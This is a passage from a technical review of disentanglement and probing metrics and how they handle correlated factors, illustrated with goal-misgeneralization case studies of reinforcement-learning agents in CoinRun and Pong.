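| Surplus codes do not change the score | no | no | no | no |
| Random codes score about 0 | no | yes | partly | partly |

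### Correlated factors

In the test of the first property, the encoder stayed fixed and only the correlation ρ between the factors changed. MCC rose to 0.97 for an encoder that blended the factors.

A small case shows why. Suppose code 1 is the coin's position plus half the wall's, and code 2 is the wall's position plus half the coin's. If both positions have the same variance, the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive for blends of this kind gives

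$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1+\rho/2}{\sqrt{5/4+\rho}}.$$

The table compares this with D and R², calculated for a linear probe and unlimited data. The last row is the correlation between coin and wall when they agree 98% of the time.

| Correlation ρ | MCC | D | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.08 | 1 |

The codes are blended to the same degree in every row. But when the wall is nearly always where the coin is, adding half the wall's position to the coin's hardly changes the pattern of values, so the blend correlates almost perfectly with the coin. Someone who saw an MCC of 0.996 would wrongly conclude that each factor had its own code.

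Joshi and colleagues state that MCC approaches 1 for blended codes as the correlation between the factors approaches 1 or −1. This does not hold for codes in which the correlated parts cancel out. For example, the codes "coin plus wall" and "coin minus wall" had an MCC of 0.71 when the factors were independent. When the factors have a correlation of 0.96, the sum has a correlation of 0.99 with the coin, but the difference has a correlation of only 0.14 with the wall, so MCC falls to 0.57. Joshi and colleagues mention one such exception, in which the factors have a correlation of −1 and both codes are the sum.

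D has the opposite problem. In the table, the correlation doesn't affect D, but D is close to zero even for codes that are only half blended. Joshi and colleagues also found in their experiments that D fell to nearly zero with any appreciable blending, which made a mildly blended code hard to distinguish from the output of a useless encoder.

Correlation can also lower D when the codes are clean. If the wall's code predicts the coin almost as well as the coin's own code does, a probe may use both and split the importance between them. If one factor is an exact function of another, such as its cube, a flexible probe can recover either factor from either code, so D stays below 1 for a perfect encoder however many samples there are. Correlation lowers MIG more. With five or more factors, MIG for clean codes dropped from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99, similar to the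 drop from 1 to 0.14 calculated for encoder 3.

R² was the only one of the four scores that passed this test, but that result applies to encoders that keep all the factors. If an encoder discards the coin and keeps the wall, a linear probe can still predict the coin from the wall with an R² of ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two. When ρ is 0.96, R² is 0.92, even though the encoder does not represent the coin.

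### Missing and redundant factors

An encoder that omits a factor should score below 1 unless the factor is redundant. Joshi and colleagues illustrate redundancy with an electrical circuit described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that outputs only temperature and current therefore loses no information about the circuit.

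The tests used encoders that copied some of ten factors exactly and dropped the others. MCC was 1 even when only one factor was left, because it scored only the factors that had a matching code. With independent factors, R² was close to the share of factors kept. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping the cube left R² and D near 1, as it should, because the probe could recover the cube from the other factor. But when the redundant factor depended on two others jointly, as voltage depends on current and resistance, dropping it affected all the scores as a loss of real information would. The flag S, which records whether the coin and the wall are on the same side, is redundant in this way. A flexible enough probe with enough data could learn such a relationship, so part of the failure probably comes from the probes and the sample size.

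The paper gives conflicting accounts of D in this experiment. According to the summary figure's caption, D stays perfect when nine of the ten factors are lost, and a proof in the appendix supports this. But the caption of the detailed figure and the description of another figure in the appendix both state that D declines steadily as factors are lost.

The same formula can give both results, depending on the importances assigned to a factor that no code predicts. The proof assumes that these are all close to zero, so the factor has no weight in the average and D stays at 1. But many implementations scale each factor's importances to sum to 1, even if the probe has learned only noise. If the noise spreads evenly over the codes, D is 0.86 with nine of ten factors kept, 0.35 with five and 0 with one. The paper does not say whether this explains the conflict.

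The choice of convention matters when an agent represents the wall but not the coin. If the agent has a single code and the two factors are independent in the test levels, D is 1 under one convention and 0 under the other. Anyone who reports D should therefore also report informativeness, which would fall under either convention.

### More codes than factors

A policy network may have hundreds of codes at the layer being scored, but only a few labelled factors. Joshi and colleagues found that with 20 factors and 40 codes, all the main scores still separated clean encoders from blended ones. They then went back to five factors and increased the number of codes.

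When each factor was spread over its own group of codes, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to 0.65 with ten, even though no code mixed factors and every factor could be recovered. MCC fell because it pairs each factor with one code and ignores the rest of the group. D correctly stayed near 1.

D was misleading when every code was a linear blend of all the factors. It rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to 0.80 with ten. A likely explanation is that a few of the 50 random blends happen to consist mostly of one factor, and the probe can rely on those. The other codes are still as blended, and a policy's head could be using any of them. Only plain duplicates of the factors left all the scores unchanged.

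### Random codes

Random codes contain no information about the factors, but with few samples they can still get a high MCC. Two unrelated variables have a true correlation of zero. In a sample of n cases, the measured correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 cases. Because MCC keeps the best pairing and ignores signs, each factor gets one of the largest chance correlations among all the codes, and with m codes to choose from, the largest is roughly

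$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with equal numbers of codes and factors and twice as many samples. Their table lists the formula's value as 0.48, which corresponds to ten codes and 20 samples. They attribute the gap to approximations that are poor at small sizes.

That explanation seems too weak if the measurement used the same sizes. With 20 samples, two unrelated variables would have a correlation of 0.83 or more less than once in 10,000 tries, and the average best match should be about 0.4. With four samples, it would be around 0.8. They held out a fifth of the samples for testing probes, which would be four of the 20, so they may have computed MCC on those alone. The effect is real either way, but 0.83 probably overstates it.

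They also advise against trusting MCC when there are more than a tenth as many codes as samples, but their formula does not support a fixed ratio. For 4,096 codes and 8,192 samples, the ratio is again one half, but the formula gives only 0.05. With 300 samples, it would give 0.24. Their other advice, to score random codes of the same size for comparison, is safer. R² stayed near zero for noise throughout because they computed it on held-out samples, where a probe that has overfitted to chance patterns does badly. More labelled samples are usually easy to collect for agents in simulators, so this is the least troublesome of the four failures.

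### What trained networks did with correlated factors

Hand-built encoders show how a score responds to a certain kind of blend, but not which blends networks learn. To find out, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Of these, 2,880 used the six kinds of variational autoencoder that Locatello and colleagues had compared on independent factors. The researchers sampled training images from three standard collections so that two factors were correlated. In pictures of an object in a room, for example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles.

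If the correlation was strong, the two factors typically merged in the codes. One code followed the direction in which size and angle increased together, and another followed the small deviations from that trend. To measure this, Träuble and colleagues calculated how hard it was to separate a given pair of factors in the codes, with higher values meaning more entanglement:

| Images and correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None |
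|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Flat shapes: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm: its two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The median for the uncorrelated pairs was 0.08 to 0.09 in the room, 0.13 for the flat shapes and 0.15 to 0.16 for the robot arm. So the correlated pair was more entangled than the median uncorrelated pair in all three collections, but the difference was large only in the room.

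The usual scores did not reveal the problem. Of the 180 models trained on the strongly correlated room images, the one with the best DCI score had still merged size with angle. It had separated the other factors well, and the score, averaged over all the factors, mostly reflected those. MCC was misleadingly high for Joshi and colleagues' blends, but it might not be here, because the merged codes resemble a sum and a difference, the exceptional case in which MCC falls.

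#### Why clean codes fit the data worse

Träuble and colleagues also proved that this kind of training works against clean codes. A standard variational autoencoder assumes that its codes are independent of one another. If it had one code for the coin and one for the wall, it would produce mismatched levels as often as matched ones, although mismatches are rare in the data. It would therefore assign too much probability to mismatched levels and too little to matched ones.

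A model that fits the data perfectly must use independent codes, but the coin and the wall are not independent. The theorem assumes that a smooth, reversible transformation can turn the true factors into independent variables. Under that assumption, the model can match the data exactly only if its codes blend the factors. Codes that keep correlated factors separate therefore fit worse than blended codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues had shown that the two can fit equally well when the factors are independent.

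The theorem does not apply directly to policies, because an agent that learns from reward need not assume that its codes are independent. Such an agent may have no incentive to separate the coin from the wall, but it does not incur the theorem's penalty if it does.

#### Repairing the codes

The merged codes still contained information about both factors. When Träuble and colleagues gave one of the models images with combinations that never occurred in training, such as a large object at a small angle, it could still reconstruct them. The codes for these images extended the grid formed by the codes for the training images, so a simple transformation might separate the factors.

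They tried this with a small number of labelled images. They trained a tree-based predictor on the labels, chose the two codes that mattered most for the correlated factors, and fitted a linear regression from those codes to the true values. They then replaced the two codes with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, the entanglement of size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. Using 10,000 labels reduced the first figure only slightly more, to 0.15. The linear repair failed in some cases, such as when a factor like colour had no natural order.

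Another remedy was to train on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, without labeling which one. Models trained this way often got a perfect DCI score even when the correlation was strong. The pairs followed the correlation, so a change in size at a fixed angle was usually small, but these small changes were enough to produce the high scores.

Both repairs need the factors to vary somewhat independently. If the coin and the wall always agree, the labels for the two factors are identical, so a regression will produce two copies of the same code. No pair of levels will differ only in the coin's position, either. This is the case in CoinRun's training levels, whereas each factor could still vary somewhat separately in even the most strongly correlated images in this study.

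### Scores meant to avoid these errors

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon et al., 2023) identifies two ways a blended encoder can get a high score. First, several factors may be matched with the same code, which is how encoder 1 got a MIG of 0.93 with only one useful code. Second, a score computed from one code at a time misses information spread over several codes, as in the example with the flag S.

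They propose two replacements. *Single-neuron classification* assigns a different code to each factor and measures how well that code alone predicts it. *Neuron knockout* measures how much a predictor's accuracy on a factor falls when the factor's assigned code is removed. Correlation would still lower the knockout score. If encoder 3 loses its code for the coin, the wall's code still predicts the coin 98% of the time, so accuracy would drop by only two percentage points even though the encoder is perfectly clean.

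#### T-MEX

In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deal with correlation directly. Their score, T-MEX ("test-based measurement exclusivity"), tests whether a code still depends on a factor once all the other factors are known.

1. Write down the expected pattern, a table V with a 1 wherever a code should depend on a factor and a 0 everywhere else.
2. For each code $c_j$ and factor $z_i$, run a statistical test of the hypothesis that the two are independent given the remaining factors:

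$$c_j \perp z_i \mid z_{\text{rest}}$$

3. Record a 1 in a second table W if the test rejects the hypothesis, and a 0 if it doesn't.
4. Count the entries in which V and W differ. This count is the T-MEX score, so lower is better.

A perfect encoder will not always score 0, because statistical tests are sometimes wrong. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and V contains two zeros, false alarms can raise the average score by up to 0.1.

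Suppose the designers expect the first code to depend on the coin and not on the wall. They collect levels in which the coin and wall are on the same side 98% of the time and run T-MEX on the encoders from the earlier example. Encoder 1's first code copies the coin. Among levels with the wall on the right, the code changes with the coin's position, so it depends on the coin. Among levels with the coin on the right, the code is always the same, so it doesn't depend on the wall. Given enough data, the result matches the expected pattern. Encoder 2's first code copies the wall, so both entries are wrong and the score is 2.

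T-MEX can distinguish these two encoders because, unlike the earlier scores, it takes the intended variable as an input, through the expected pattern. It can also detect the flag S. When the wall is held on one side, the flag changes with the coin, so a sufficiently flexible test will show that the flag depends on both factors.

#### Why R-squared misleads

Yao and colleagues use a linear example to show what goes wrong without the conditioning step. Let one factor influence another,

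$$z_2 = a z_1 + e,$$

where e is noise that is independent of $z_1$. Suppose a code contains $z_1$ and nothing else. The R² for predicting $z_2$ from that code is then

$$R^2(z_2,c)=\frac{a^2\,\text{Var}(z_1)}{a^2\,\text{Var}(z_1)+\text{Var}(e)}\;R^2(z_1,c).$$

If a = 1, $z_1$ has a variance of 1, and a code predicts $z_1$ perfectly, then the R² for $z_2$ is 0.91 when the noise has a variance of 0.1 and 0.09 when it has a variance of 10. The code is the same in both cases and has no information about $z_2$ beyond what $z_1$ provides. So R² measures how predictable a factor is, which depends on the environment as well as on the code.

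They also criticise MCC, saying it would be 1 for a linear blend of two factors. This is too strong, because Joshi and colleagues' formula for the same kind of blend gives an MCC that approaches 1 only as the factors become almost perfectly correlated.

#### Three models compared

In a simulation, Yao and colleagues trained a network to produce a code that depends only on a hidden factor $z_1$, using data that also contained two related factors, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Model A trained for 50,001 steps and model B for 51. Model C added $0.2z_2 - 0.1z_3$ to model A's code. The table gives averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each.

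| Model | T-MEX (lower is better) | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C, deliberately contaminated | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

Model A's T-MEX score is about what false alarms alone would produce. Its R² values for $z_2$ and $z_3$ are high, although its code should contain neither factor. They are even higher than those of model C, whose code contains both. Someone who used R² to look for unwanted factors would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

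The table also shows a limitation of T-MEX, which counts dependencies without measuring their size. Model C follows $z_1$ much more closely than model B does, but it gets the worse score because the tests detected both traces of contamination in every dataset. With enough samples, even a negligible trace would add a full point.

#### When the correlate almost always agrees

T-MEX requires samples in which one factor varies while the others stay the same, and these become rarer the more often the coin and the wall agree. For a linear relationship with noise, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.96 requires about 13 times as many samples as independent factors do, 0.99 requires 50 times as many, and 0.999 requires 500 times. If the coin and the wall always agree, no number of samples is enough, because the wall's side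 determines the coin's. The tests then find no dependence on either factor, and encoders 1 and 2 both score 1.

The choice of test also matters, because no valid test can detect every kind of dependence when the variables being held fixed are continuous, according to a proof cited by Yao and colleagues. Their test checks whether knowing the extra variable changes the average prediction, so it can miss a dependence that affects only the spread. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, T-MEX stayed near its best value for clean codes at every correlation they tried, but it failed when there were missing factors or surplus codes.

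Designers can help by collecting more of the rare cases. Yao and colleagues point out that T-MEX remains valid on a biased selection of data if the selection preserves the conditional independence between codes and factors. Ideally, the coin and the wall would vary independently in the test levels.

#### Codes and actions

Even on ideal data, T-MEX describes only the codes, so encoder 3 passes perfectly whichever of its codes the head reads.

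The test can be applied to a model's final output as well as to internal codes. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues applied it to the outputs of 2,400 classifiers trained to recognise grooming in videos of treated and untreated ants. They tested whether a classifier's answer still depended on the treatment once the true behaviour was known. Among the classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those that passed gave more accurate estimates of the treatment's effect on grooming. The same test could check whether an agent's actions depend on the coin once the wall and the other factors are known. This would test the whole policy, including the head, and would require levels in which the coin and the wall are in different places.

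## CoinRun: an agent that runs past the coin

A program generates every CoinRun level, so researchers can easily change where the coin goes and separate it from the end wall. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents generalize. The character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach the coin. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps.

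Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method that trains two outputs together. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward the agent can still expect, and training uses this estimate to evaluate the actor's choices. In these agents, the actor and critic both take as input the codes from one shared image-processing network.

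After training the agents, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure was much rarer when even 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

### How often the agent gets the coin anyway

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins, where it got the coin in 59.13% of levels. They compared it with a simple program that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. That program got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

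The gap of 3.63 percentage points is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was heading for the coin. The trained agent avoids monsters and lava, so it survives longer and has more opportunities to run into the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap.

Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison when they replicated the experiment with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes. They tested the same agents twice, changing only whether the coin was visible, and the average reward was nearly identical. Agents that headed for the coin would have earned less when they couldn't see it, so this is good evidence that these agents did not act on it to any useful extent.

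Langosco and colleagues' results are slightly less clear. They calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often, so it may have responded weakly to the coin. Their rates are not directly comparable with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

### One set of codes, two targets

Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the coin affected the critic. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that the coin might still matter somewhat.

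The agent could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. When the end wall was made permeable to test this, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. However, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin is in training. So the actor seems to move right regardless of the wall, while the critic assigns high value to being next to it, even though both use the same codes.

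This is a real case of the problem with encoder 3, where two heads could use the same codes for different goals. A disentanglement score for the shared network would be a single number, so it could not describe the targets of both the actor and the critic. The result also shows how easily an analyst can choose the wrong factors. A table with one column for the coin and one for the wall has no column for "further right", and an actor that always moves right doesn't need to represent the position of either object.

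### An agent that can ask for help

These tests don't show whether the agent's codes contain the coin's position. The actor would run past the coin if its codes lacked that information or if it ignored the information. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came across this question in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, while studying whether agents could avoid the failure by asking for help.

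One agent trained with PPO on ordinary levels and another on levels with moved coins. The first, the "weak agent", played levels with moved coins, and the second served as an expert. At every step, a rule determined whether to use the weak agent's action or request one from the expert. Each experiment used 1,000 levels.

Under the first rules, the weak agent requested help when its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. This improved the results, but most requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a network trained on ordinary levels to flag unusual inputs. They applied it to either the raw images or the codes in the agent's penultimate layer, the last layer before the actions. The detector worked better on the codes than on the images, but neither version beat requesting help at random moments.

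To see how much better a rule could be, they trained a helper policy directly on levels with moved coins, again with PPO. Its only choice at each step was between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One helper received the raw images, and the other received only the weak agent's penultimate-layer codes. Both did much better than all the earlier rules, and better than the expert playing alone. But they asked for help at different times:

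| Helper's input | Requests with coin present | Requests with coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's codes | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The helper given codes tended to ask near ledges, and its requests did not seem to depend on the coin's location. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, where the weak agent might jump over them, so asking near ledges is a good strategy for a helper that can't detect coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's codes do not capture whether a coin is present.

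The comparison gives some support to this inference. Both helpers learned with the same method from the same kind of levels, but only the helper with images learned to respond to the coin. If the codes had contained the coin in an easily usable form, the helper with codes would probably have learned to respond to it too.

However, the evidence is indirect, because the helper is itself a policy trained by reward. A policy can ignore something that its input contains, especially if a correlate, such as ledges for the coin, already works well. A helper's limits may also come from how it learns. A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and attributed the methods' shortfall to their reliance on a simple class of policies.

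Training a probe to predict the coin's position from the codes would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues do not report doing this. They also examined only one layer, and an earlier layer might detect the coin even if that information never reaches the last one.

The paper's own numbers suggest that the codes contain at least a little information about the coin. The helper with codes asked for help less than half as often when the coin was present, and it saw only the codes, so any link between its requests and the coin must have come through them. If the coin is present half the time, the two request rates imply about 0.01 bits of information about its presence. This small amount could come from the surroundings in which coins tend to appear.

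### A coin detector in another network

Trinh and colleagues suggest that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward. But an earlier paper, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), found a coin detector in an agent trained with PPO. That agent was trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues trained theirs, and the coin was always at the end of the level.

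They used *attribution*, which divides one output of a network among the codes that contributed to it. They applied it to the critic's estimate, using codes from the third of the five convolutional layers that process the image. They then combined codes with similar contributions into a few features and looked at the images that activated each feature most. One feature responded strongly to coins and usually raised the critic's estimate. Others responded to obstacles such as buzzsaws and enemies.

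The coin feature responded both to the coin and to a small square in the corner of the image that shows the agent's horizontal speed. This might lower its modularity, even though someone could tell the two responses apart by checking where in the image each occurs.

A coincidence in one level showed that the feature affected the critic. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall, and the network responded as if it were a coin. The critic's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

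#### Why the results can differ

This seems to contradict Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no discernible effect on their critic. But the networks differed in size and training time, and the studies used slightly different versions of the game. Hilton and colleagues also examined the coin only in its usual place. They point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network can divide the credit between them in many ways. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, it could be

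$$V=V_0+a\cdot\text{coin}+b\cdot\text{wall},\qquad a+b=2,$$

where coin and wall equal 1 when they are visible and 0 otherwise. Hilton and colleagues give the examples a = 1, b = 1 and a = 3, b = −1. The choice a = 0, b = 2 would fit the training levels equally well and would produce a critic like Langosco and colleagues'. The three critics differ only when a coin appears without a wall, or a wall without a coin.

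The difference from Trinh and colleagues' result could also come from the choice of layer. Hilton and colleagues found the coin in a middle layer, while Trinh and colleagues looked at the last layer before the actions. A network could detect the coin in an earlier layer and discard that information before the last one.

Even the network with the coin detector ignores a moved coin and runs to the end of the level, unless it happens to hit the coin on the way. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, but the result still shows how little we can infer about the policy from a detector. Part of the behaviour may arise because coins never appear in the left half of the image in training, and the detector is mostly inactive there. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that kept jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it. Such an agent may be unable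 to detect a coin on its left, so its failure to turn back is weaker evidence about its goal than its failure to stop for a coin ahead.

#### Removing a feature

Hilton and colleagues also showed how to test whether a policy uses a feature. They edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they did the same for enemies moving left, failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%. They did not report an edit for coins, which would have been the relevant test here.

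The edit did not remove all of the network's information about buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible, without editing the network, raised the failure rate to 32.20%. The network must have had other ways of detecting them, so an analyst who looks for the coin in only one feature can't conclude that the rest of the network doesn't represent it.

### When a low score can refute

As with the flag S, the head cannot act on a variable that even a flexible probe cannot recover from the codes. To put this in terms of mutual information, let z be the coin's position, c all the codes at one layer and a the action. Then

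$$I(a;z)\le I(c;z).$$

Low informativeness can therefore refute the claim that a policy tracks the intended variable, but high informativeness cannot confirm it.

This test has to include everything the head receives. Shah and colleagues' agents had a memory, so a coin missing from the codes for the current image might still be stored from an earlier one. The layer can be early or late, as long as no information bypasses it.

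The probe must also be good enough, because a failed probe is weaker evidence than zero mutual information. One check is to train a similar probe on the raw images. If that probe can't find the coin either, the first probe's failure is only weak evidence that the codes lack information about the coin. The helper with images gave Trinh and colleagues a similar check by showing that their training method could learn to respond to the coin.

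#### When the correlate reveals the coin's place

On the ordinary training levels, a probe can predict the coin's position perfectly from codes that contain only the wall's position, so high informativeness doesn't even show that the codes encode the coin's position. The inequality still holds, but it now gives little help in ruling out that they do, because the score can be low only if the codes also lack the wall's position.

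Moving the coin to random places helps, but it may not remove every correlate of its position. Suppose a level has ten possible places for the coin, two of them on ledges, and the coin is on one of those ledges 60% of the time. A probe given only the ledges' positions can choose one at random and be right 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess among all ten places. An analyst might take that accuracy as evidence that the codes contain the coin's position.

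It is better to hold the other factors fixed, as T-MEX does. If w stands for those factors, including the wall and the ledges, the information that the codes add about the coin is

$$I(c;z\mid w)=H(z\mid w)-H(z\mid w,c).$$

The same inequality implies that, with w held fixed, the actions cannot depend on the coin more than the codes do. A value of zero for the codes would therefore rule out a policy that responds to the coin itself, even if the ledges allow a probe to guess where the coin is.

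Like T-MEX, this measure needs levels in which the coin moves. On the ordinary training levels, H(z|w) is zero, so the result is zero even for an encoder that copies the coin perfectly.

In a simulator, an analyst can show the network the same scene with and without the coin and compare the codes. The codes will rarely be identical, because changing a few pixels usually changes some of them slightly. The analyst then has to look at the agent's actions to find out whether the change matters. Shah and colleagues' test with the invisible coin did roughly this, without measuring any codes.

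Examining the codes is still useful for predicting what retraining could achieve. If the codes don't represent the coin, retraining the head alone cannot teach the agent to find it. Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent on levels with moved coins, using a reward function inferred from unlabelled images and a person's single choice between two candidates. After 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. By Shah and colleagues' definition, such quick improvement suggests that the agent already had some of the required capability. But retraining may have changed the encoder as well as the head, so the result doesn't show that the codes represented the coin beforehand.

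## Pong: an agent that follows the opponent's paddle

In CoinRun, it is hard to tell whether an agent's codes contain the coin's position. An experiment with the Atari game Pong avoids this problem by giving the agent each object's position as a separate, named number. Pong is a simple form of table tennis in which the agent and a computer-controlled opponent move their paddles up and down. A player scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

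The intended variable is the ball's height, because the agent has to bring its paddle to that height to return the ball. The height of the opponent's paddle is a correlate, because the game moves that paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.996 between the two heights, recorded every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. The rank correlations were 0.995 (Spearman) and 0.964 (Kendall).

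### Agents built from named variables

Delfosse and colleagues came across this correlation while testing a type of agent whose decisions people can read. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer that forces a model to express what it passes on as quantities with human names, such as an object's position or colour. Earlier researchers had used such layers mainly to classify images. This agent has two in a row, one for objects and one for relations between them, and it chooses an action in three steps:

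1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, including type, size, colour, and current and previous positions. In these experiments, software read the properties from the game's memory almost without error.
2. A fixed set of named functions computes relations from the properties. One function gives the vertical distance between two objects, for example, and another gives an object's velocity.
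3. A decision tree compares these quantities with thresholds until it arrives at an action. To build the tree, the researchers trained a small neural network with PPO and then fitted a tree that imitates it.

The first two steps are the encoder, and the tree is the head. In a skiing game, one branch of the tree steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In Pong, the researchers traced the tree's decisions and found that it compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen, but it is less clear why flicker would matter to an agent that gets object positions from the game's memory.

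### Taking the opponent away

This was not apparent from the scores in ordinary Pong. After 20 million frames of training, an image-based agent averaged 16.4 and the object-based agent 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested the trained agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. In a second version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its height no longer indicates the ball's position as the ball approaches the agent. In later experiments, agents' performance also dropped sharply in this version.

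To repair the object-based agent, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects, which also removed every relation to the opponent, and trained it again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent. Its success against the invisible opponent was almost guaranteed, since hiding the opponent no longer changes the agent's inputs. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can play well without the opponent's position. The researchers also removed some other properties, such as colour, so the two agents differ in more than one way.

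Delfosse and colleagues also report that agents did not rely on the opponent when trained with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball.

### Perfectly separate variables

Nobody calculated disentanglement scores for these agents, but we can estimate them by treating the current heights of the ball and the two paddles as the codes and scoring them on data in which the three heights vary independently. Each code copies one factor, so MIG, modularity, DCI and MCC would all be close to 1. The unguided agent, which still receives the opponent's position, is therefore a real example of encoder 3 with a head that uses the wrong code.

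The result depends on which codes we score. Including previous positions would lower MIG because they nearly duplicate the current ones. Scores for the relations would also be lower, since the distance between the paddles combines two factors. Whichever codes we score, the agent had access to the ball's height as a clean, separate number.

T-MEX is designed for correlated factors, but even it would have difficulty with data from ordinary play. At a correlation of 0.996, it would need about 125 times as many samples as it would for independent factors, assuming a linear relationship with noise.

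Separate variables may have made the shortcut easier to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO agents trained on Pong with six kinds of input. One agent received ordinary greyscale images, and another received the objects' properties as a list of numbers. The other four received images with the background removed, and for three of those agents, plain boxes replaced the objects.

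| Agent's input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 21 | −4.38 | not reported |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |
| Objects without background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by object type | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| Boxes in a separate image for each type | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |

All six agents had perfect scores in ordinary Pong. When the opponent stopped following the ball, the agent with the cleanest variables lost every point, while the agent that saw the objects without a background won nearly every point.

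Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to removing the background and using convolutional networks together, because these networks favour relations between nearby parts of an image. The ball is close to the agent's own paddle when it bounces off it, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. In a list of numbers, no object is nearer than any other. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test the two changes separately, and the agent with greyscale images did badly despite its convolutional network. The averages are also uncertain. With three training runs per input, the 95% interval for white boxes in the "opponent stops" version runs from −2 to 20.

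### Is following the opponent a mistake?

One could fairly object that the agent did nothing wrong. It earned reward for winning points, and in training the height of the opponent's paddle predicted the ball's height very well. A person who had trouble seeing the ball might also watch the opponent's paddle. On this view, the agent is still trying to return the ball and uses the opponent's paddle only to locate it.

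The objection is right about training, where the reward gave the agent little incentive to follow the ball rather than the opponent's paddle. But training did not produce what the designers wanted, an agent that returns the ball whatever the opponent does.

It is less clear whether this counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires the agent to keep acting capably, as though it were optimising a different reward. An agent that skilfully keeps its paddle level with a motionless opponent might qualify, but one that moves aimlessly once the opponent disappears looks more like a capability failure. To tell these cases apart, we would need a record of the paddle's movements, which a game score doesn't provide.

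The hidden-opponent test shows that the agents' play depended on seeing the opponent, but not that they ignored the ball, because an agent that used both might also fail when the opponent was hidden. The agents had never played without a visible opponent, so the unfamiliar input could have caused part of the drop in performance.

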